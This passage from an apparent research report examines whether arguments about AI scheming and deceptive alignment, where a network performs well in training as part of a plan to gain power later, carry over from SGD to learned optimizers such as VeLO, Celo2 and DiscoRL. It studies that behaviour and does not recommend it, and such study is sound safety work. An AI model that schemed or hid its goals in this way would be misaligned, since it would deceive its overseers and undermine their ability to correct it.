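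These percentages depend on the conditions still holding after the few hundred steps the researchers could check. The guarantee is only that training converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and in a neural network such a point can have a high loss. The conditions also don't suit training on small random batches, where a good step can temporarily raise the loss.

Other papers bound performance directly. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) bounds how many tasks researchers need to estimate the validation loss to a given accuracy. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many tasks. Some bounds are too loose to be useful. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) calculates bounds on a learned solver's performance that hold with 99% probability, but one bound was worse than the actual result of every optimizer in the comparison.

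All of these statistical bounds assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the sample, so they wouldn't cover the unfamiliar tasks on which VeLO failed. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) avoids this assumption by calculating the worst possible result over a class of convex problems and including it in meta-training. This gives a guarantee for unfamiliar tasks, but only within that class.

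Ochs and Sucker's framework could also provide statistical bounds on implicit bias, because it applies to almost any measurable property of a training run. For example, researchers could check how often a rule ends near the smallest exact fit on sample regression problems, then bound how often it will do so on similar ones. For a large neural network, they would first need a property they can measure without knowing all the solutions, such as the network's predictions on a chosen set of unfamiliar inputs.

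## What happens to arguments about training when the rule is learned

No theorem describes which solution AdamW or any learned rule reaches in a large language model. Researchers who want to predict what kind of AI system training will produce therefore rely on informal arguments, most of which assume training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant.

The most detailed of these arguments concern scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argues that scheming is the default outcome of machine learning. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that understands its own situation. Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) puts it at perhaps 0.1%.

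All of these papers are about SGD, not learned rules, so applying their arguments to a learned rule is this report's reconstruction. The wording of the numbered premises is also this report's. Italics in the premises mark what each argument assumes about the update rule.

### Learned rules and networks that plan

The term "learned optimizer" can cause confusion because *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) uses similar words for something else, a trained network that itself optimizes, which it calls a mesa-optimizer. Such a network searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. The procedure that trained the network, usually gradient descent, is the base optimizer.

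VeLO is the base optimizer when it trains another network, because it changes that network's weights. A game-playing network that compares possible moves within its own calculations would be a mesa-optimizer, whether Adam or VeLO trained it. VeLO is also a trained network, but it probably isn't a mesa-optimizer by this definition, because it calculates one update from its inputs without searching among alternatives, and the loss comes from outside VeLO.

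*Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that even if the base optimizer's objective is safe, the mesa-optimizer's may not be. A learned rule adds another place where a mismatch can arise. The rule's biases may not match the outer objective, as when meta-training on corrupted images gave robustness to only some kinds of corruption. The network trained by the rule may then also have goals that don't match the training loss, and the arguments about scheming are about these goals.

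### Arguments that need only the data and a low loss

Hubinger begins by arguing that good performance in training can't show whether a network is scheming:

1. A network that shares its designers' goals and a network that schemes can behave identically on all the training data.
2. *The update rule reaches a low training loss.*
3. A low training loss therefore doesn't show which of the two networks training has produced.

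This argument still holds when a learned rule replaces SGD, because its second premise requires only that the rule works, which anyone can check by looking at the loss.

Some arguments about how to improve training still hold when the update rule is learned, because they don't depend on which rule is used. Hubinger describes an agent that was supposed to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the level, so the agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. If designers put the coin in other places, an agent that always goes right will lose reward, so any update rule that trains an agent to get high reward on the new levels must produce some other behavior.

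The data alone don't determine what that other behavior will be. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes, and the agent learned to seek the coin. The comment notes that the agent could instead have learned something strange that happened to fit those few episodes. The result is therefore evidence about the bias of the update rule and network used in that experiment. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a learned rule to get similar evidence about that rule's bias.

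No update rule, learned or hand-designed, can make a network learn a function that its architecture can't represent, and a given rule may also fail to reach functions that the architecture can represent. Pascanu and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which can in principle carry out any computation. Their gradients often shrink to almost nothing or become enormous over long sequences, so gradient-based training may never find some of those computations. A learned rule might reach a different set of functions, although one that relies on the same gradients would face much the same difficulty.

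### A preference for simple or fast networks

One of Hubinger's arguments for expecting scheming assumes that similar training runs end at much the same solution, whatever happens early on:

1. Every capable network needs a similar understanding of the world and a similar ability to plan, so the candidates differ mainly in their goals.
2. A schemer's goal can be very simple, such as having as many gold coins as possible in the long run, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. An aligned network needs the goal its designers intended, which may be complex.
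3. *Among networks that perform equally well, the update rule favors simpler ones.*
4. Training therefore favors schemers.

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights contain. A second consideration is speed, meaning how much computation the network does when it runs. A schemer needs extra computation to work out that pursuing the designers' goal serves its own, so a preference for fast networks would make scheming less likely.

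Carlsmith points out that simplicity can matter in two ways. It can improve performance, for instance by freeing some of the weights for other uses, or the training process can prefer simple networks even when their performance is equal. Speed can matter in similar ways, and the distinction determines what happens when the update rule is learned:

| Why simplicity or speed might matter | What this depends on | With an unanalyzed learned rule |
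|---|---|---|
| A simple goal leaves more weights for other uses | The network's limited size | Survives |
| The rule prefers simple networks at equal loss | The rule's implicit bias | Needs new measurements |
| The network's size limits how much it can compute per output | The architecture | Survives |
| The rule prefers fast networks at equal loss | The rule's implicit bias | Needs new measurements |

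The remaining reason for favoring simple goals gives little support to the conclusion about scheming. Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand what its designers want, so it saves only the weights needed to turn that understanding into a goal. Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning to outweigh this saving, but thinks both could be too small to matter.

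The simplicity argument for scheming depends mostly on the learned rule's own bias. Part of the evidence that SGD prefers simple functions is that networks with random weights tend to compute them. A learned rule would share this preference if the volume hypothesis held for it, meaning that it reached solutions roughly in proportion to how much of the space of weights they occupy. Nobody has tested whether the hypothesis holds for a learned rule.

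Another explanation depends on gradient descent. Pascanu and colleagues describe the view that larger networks have many more minima, so gradient descent is likely to find one near its starting point. Since the starting weights are usually small, the final weights will be small too, which may help the network generalize. They note that an update rule that takes very large steps, or doesn't search locally, would lose this effect. The 2020 learned optimizer that pulled weights toward zero might favor small weights for an unrelated reason.

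"Simple" can also mean different things. In the two-weight regression example, (2.5, 0) is the simplest exact fit if simplicity means using the fewest inputs, but neither gradient descent nor sign descent finds it. Showing that a learned rule is biased toward small weights would therefore not show that it is biased toward short algorithms, which is the kind of simplicity in Hubinger's argument.

Even if a learned rule favors networks that compute quickly, that preference may not prevent scheming. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy penalty on computing time could fail to prevent it, because the network could itself carry out a form of meta-learning.

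### Counting arguments

Carlsmith also sets out a counting argument for scheming:

1. Networks that perform well without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. Schemers that perform well can have a very wide range of goals, provided scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer that performs well than to be a non-schemer that performs well.
4. *The update rule is about equally likely to reach any network that performs well.*
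5. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't list the fourth premise, but identifies it as the most natural way to get from the third premise to the conclusion, and doubts that it is true.

Belrose and Pope attack this step with a parallel argument. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and generalize, so by the same reasoning, networks should almost always fail on new data. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on the other problems, yet the network generalized.

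The disagreement is easier to see if the odds of scheming are split into two factors:

odds of scheming = (number of schemers / number of non-schemers) × (chance of reaching a given schemer / chance of reaching a given non-schemer)

Suppose there are 1,000 schemers for every non-schemer. If the update rule is 10 times as likely to reach any given non-schemer as any given schemer, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of scheming, a probability of 99%. If it is 10,000 times as likely, the probability is 9%. We therefore can't estimate the probability from the count without also knowing this relative likelihood, which depends on the update rule.

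The assumption that this factor equals 1 fails for both SGD and the best-tested learned rules. Networks trained with VeLO and Celo2 classify new images well, so these rules don't pick at random from all the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments therefore still holds for these rules.

Their positive case against scheming, by contrast, relies on what networks trained by existing methods tend to learn. They argue that such networks favor functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could succeed. Researchers would have to measure this tendency again in networks trained with a learned rule. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. This argument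 may carry over better to learned rules because it depends more on the architecture.

Ignorance about a learned rule can make the counting argument look stronger than it is. The general form of the argument, given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. We are less likely to have such a reason when the rule hasn't been analyzed. But the rule still has some bias, and not knowing what it is doesn't make all outcomes equally likely.

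Several comments on Belrose and Pope's essay defend a different version of the counting argument, which weights each possible goal by its simplicity instead of counting all goals equally. This version doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalize. But it assumes the update rule prefers simple solutions, so it needs the same new measurements as the simplicity argument.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a vaguer version: there seem to be many ways for a network to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to rule it out. This version assumes nothing specific about SGD, so it still applies when the rule is learned. Belrose and Pope consider it no better than the strict version, because people could once have made the same argument about overfitting.

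The same objection applies to a counting argument about the learned rules themselves, because the outer loop has biases of its own. In that argument, many rules get the same outer score and most of them might have unwelcome biases, so the outer loop will probably find one that does. Searches for plasticity rules have found both familiar gradient methods and rules that produced bizarre activity, so we can't safely assume either result.

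### Arguments from small, improving steps

Other arguments depend on the path that training takes. Carlsmith describes one that concerns a network partway through training:

1. When the network comes to understand that it is being trained, its goals don't yet lead to the highest possible reward.
2. By then it knows enough about its training to scheme.
3. *SGD makes whichever change improves performance most easily, and the easiest change is to turn the network into a schemer.*
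4. SGD therefore turns the network into a schemer.

Hubinger defends the third premise with the example of a network that wants gold coins in the current episode of training. If SGD extended this goal to all future coins, the network would have a reason to do whatever training rewards, to collect coins later. Hubinger considers this a short and simple change with a large immediate benefit. Improving the original goal until it matched the designers' intent exactly would take many steps, each with a smaller benefit.

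Carlsmith raises an objection that also relies on how SGD works. SGD changes the weights in tiny steps, so it can't jump from one goal to another, and it follows a path only if each step improves performance according to the gradient. If a network's goal is to get coins, extending that goal over a slightly longer period may bring no benefit until the period is long enough to motivate scheming, so SGD might never begin to extend it. Carlsmith also points out that training has already pushed the network toward the designers' goal, so the current network may be closer to an aligned version than to a scheming one.

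Both the argument and the objection about tiny changes assume that each step improves performance. Learned rules do not, in general, satisfy this assumption. For example, VeLO's loss can rise partway through a run. Suppose the loss at four successive points along a path is 2.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.4. A rule that takes only improving steps stops at the second point. If similar rises were common in the meta-training tasks, a rule could have learned to continue past them, in which case it would reach 0.4.

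The assumption isn't strictly true of Adam either, since its momentum can move the weights in a direction that raises the loss for a while. But momentum follows a fixed formula, while meta-training can shape when a learned rule lets the loss rise temporarily.

Carlsmith roughly defines the easiest change as the direction in which reward rises most steeply, but a learned rule need not move in that direction. It might cross a stretch with no immediate benefit, which weakens Carlsmith's objection. This doesn't make scheming more likely overall. The rule might also cross the stretches that make the designers' goal hard to reach, so Hubinger's comparison of the two paths no longer holds.

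Part of the assumption still holds. Learned optimizers also change the weights in many small steps. Their inputs can include how much of the run is over, as VeLO's do, but not where later steps will lead, so, like Adam, they can't base an update on a distant solution. They can only apply update patterns that worked on the meta-training tasks, which for Celo2 were four tiny image classifiers. These patterns may include continuing through a temporary rise in the loss, but are very unlikely to include anything specific to a network's goals.

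A learned rule could also make the final network depend more on its training history. Hubinger leans slightly toward the view that history matters little, partly because SGD reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling does. But VeLO and Disco103 both carry memory through a training run, and transplanting Disco103's memory between agents changed how well they learned. The evidence from SGD is therefore a poor guide to how much history matters for such rules.

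### Extrapolation from networks trained with Adam

Many predictions about future AI systems don't rely on any theory of training. They rely on experience with existing networks, nearly all of which people trained with Adam or another hand-designed optimizer:

1. Existing networks have a certain property.
2. *The rule that trains future networks will have similar effects to the rules that trained existing ones.*
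3. Future networks will have the property too.

Belrose and Pope reason this way when they argue that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalizing as people want, since otherwise it would have no economic value. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on training data predicts performance on test data across many tasks and architectures, even when the test data look fairly different.

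How far such arguments extend to a learned rule depends on which property of the trained network they concern. Several learned optimizers produce networks whose accuracy on ordinary test data is similar to or better than Adam's on many tasks. Researchers have much less evidence about how these networks behave on unfamiliar inputs or how much they forget when they learn something new. Pascanu and colleagues' experiments with Shampoo showed that the choice of optimizer can affect forgetting even among hand-designed rules.

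One of Hubinger's examples could be used to test, with little compute, whether learned optimizers change which features a network relies on. Researchers train a network to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then swap the colors to see whether it sorts by color or by shape. Either rule fits the training data perfectly, but according to Hubinger, networks consistently go by color. Researchers could repeat this with VeLO and Celo2, using the same architecture and starting weights. If the networks still went by color, that would suggest the preference comes mainly from the architecture and data, at least for simple images.

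Extrapolation can fail even when the update rule stays the same. Hubinger cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data, and the resulting models sometimes generalized in completely different ways. So a difference between one network trained with Adam and one trained with a learned rule could be due to chance.

### Reasons to expect little change

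Some of the arguments change a lot when the rule is learned, but the trained networks might not differ much. Learned optimizers still use gradients and familiar mechanisms such as momentum, and they train the same architectures on the same data. If these factors determine most of what a network learns, conclusions about Adam should usually apply to learned optimizers too.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives the related reason that people are likely to remain the main designers of learning algorithms. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computing to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may take weeks of computing to test each time,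 and they rest on a few general principles that people can understand.

Byrnes points out that if a search for an AGI's learning algorithm had to wait months for each result, it would get only dozens of bits of information in a practical amount of time, enough to tune some settings but not to design an algorithm from scratch. Learned optimizers avoid this problem by meta-training on small tasks, but the resulting rules can fail on large ones. Celo2 improved on VeLO by leaving more of the design to people, which fits Byrnes's argument.

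Byrnes also predicted that an algorithm found by blind search would run very inefficiently. For example, it might have to sort a list by multiplying matrices, because nobody knew to give it a sorting routine. So far, this has been a smaller problem for learned optimizers. VeLO at most roughly doubled the computation used in training, though it is far simpler than the algorithms Byrnes had in mind.

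Other parts of the case now look weaker. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that meta-learning only adjusted parts of human designs. Since then, Google has used Lion in production, and DiscoRL has outperformed the best hand-designed rules on Atari games. The searches that found them still relied heavily on human designs, since Lion's began with AdamW and DiscoRL's kept an ordinary optimizer. AI agents now also write optimizers in readable code, a possibility Byrnes left out when he contrasted human engineers with blind search.

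*AI-GAs* (2019) argues, contrary to what Byrnes expects, that hand-designed learning algorithms will eventually be replaced by learned ones, as other hand-designed solutions have been throughout the history of machine learning. The record is mixed so far, since learned rules have done well in reinforcement learning, but Muon, the most widely adopted new optimizer for language models, was designed by humans.

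Learned rules could have different biases from Adam even if people remain the main designers. Rules that use the same gradients can reach different solutions, as the three rules in the two-weight regression example did. Familiar mechanisms don't guarantee the same biases either, since clipping, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their learned optimizers, can change the solution by itself. The shared architecture is the best reason to expect similar networks, but the evidence for its influence mostly concerns accuracy on test data, not how a network behaves in unfamiliar situations.

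### Reasons to expect a large change

The main reason to expect a large change is that the outer loop selects a rule by its results over many steps. A rule can therefore acquire biases because of their delayed effects, whereas gradient descent's formula was not selected for its results on a particular set of tasks. Metz and colleagues used about ten times as many steps per unroll as earlier work on learned optimizers. Krueger and colleagues showed in simple simulations that adding an outer loop can make learners give up immediate performance for later gains.

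Meta-training can select only on differences that appear while it runs. The networks in Celo2's meta-training were far too simple to scheme, so the outer loop could not have favored or penalized scheming. If Celo2 affects the chance of scheming in a large network, it does so by accident, through biases that the outer objective never measured. These biases could be harmless, but nobody has a good argument that they must be, and good results on small tasks wouldn't reveal them.

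Designers can influence the biases a learned rule would otherwise acquire by accident, at least when they know which bias they want and can study it in a simple model. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) analyzes training on a simple loss with noisy gradients to find when it is stable, then uses the results to change a learned optimizer's design and meta-training. The changes made training more stable and improved results on several neural networks.

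The case for a large change is stronger for rules like DiscoRL, which set the targets that an agent learns from and so affect what it learns to do. The comparison with evolution, which Byrnes rejects as a picture of how people will build AGI, is more relevant to these rules. Byrnes instead compares the genome to code that people write, and a person's lifetime of learning to training. When a search produces the learning rule, that search plays the role of evolution.

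Evolution selected for reproduction, but as Carlsmith notes, people pursue things like pleasure and status, which are only imperfectly related to it. A learned reinforcement-learning rule could fail similarly. It might set targets that led to high returns in its meta-training environments and keep setting them in environments where they no longer do. This too is a reconstruction, and DiscoRL's good results on unfamiliar games show that this failure isn't inevitable. An important difference from evolution is that agents trained with DiscoRL still receive rewards that their designers chose, and the rule takes those rewards into account.

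Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning as it works, the way humans do. If a learned rule controlled that learning, the rule's biases would continue to shape the system after its release. Tests done before release would then predict the system's later behavior less well, particularly if the rule had a memory.

### How much anyone knew about Adam

Both of these positions compare learned rules with Adam as if Adam's biases were well understood. Hubinger says researchers don't understand the biases of machine learning very well, and so examines two accounts of them instead of relying on one. The theorems about Adam mostly assume conditions that large language models don't meet. On this view, replacing Adam with a learned rule weakens the arguments only a little, because they were never well supported.

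The disagreement about scheming supports this view. Carlsmith's estimate is about 250 times as high as Belrose and Pope's. They define the question slightly differently, but both consider training with existing methods, so a learned rule can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from disputes that have little to do with update rules, such as whether future AI systems will have distinct internal goals. Belrose and Pope argue that a network's goals are just a way of describing its behavior, which would undermine any argument that counts goals or compares their simplicity, whichever rule trained the network.

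The view is convincing as a criticism of arguments that predict a network's goals from a supposed bias of SGD. But it overlooks people's experience with Adam. They have trained a great many networks with it, studied how those networks behave and learned which problems to look for. They can use this experience without a theorem, just as a doctor can know a drug's common side effects without knowing how it causes them.

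Much of that experience would not apply to a new learned rule. Observations about Adam accumulate because its formula stays the same across projects, but every new meta-training run can produce a rule with different biases. Developers can avoid starting over by reusing one set of parameters, as others have done with VeLO and Disco103 since their release. If enough people used the same learned rule, they could in time come to know it as well as they know Adam, even if nobody derived its biases from its parameters.
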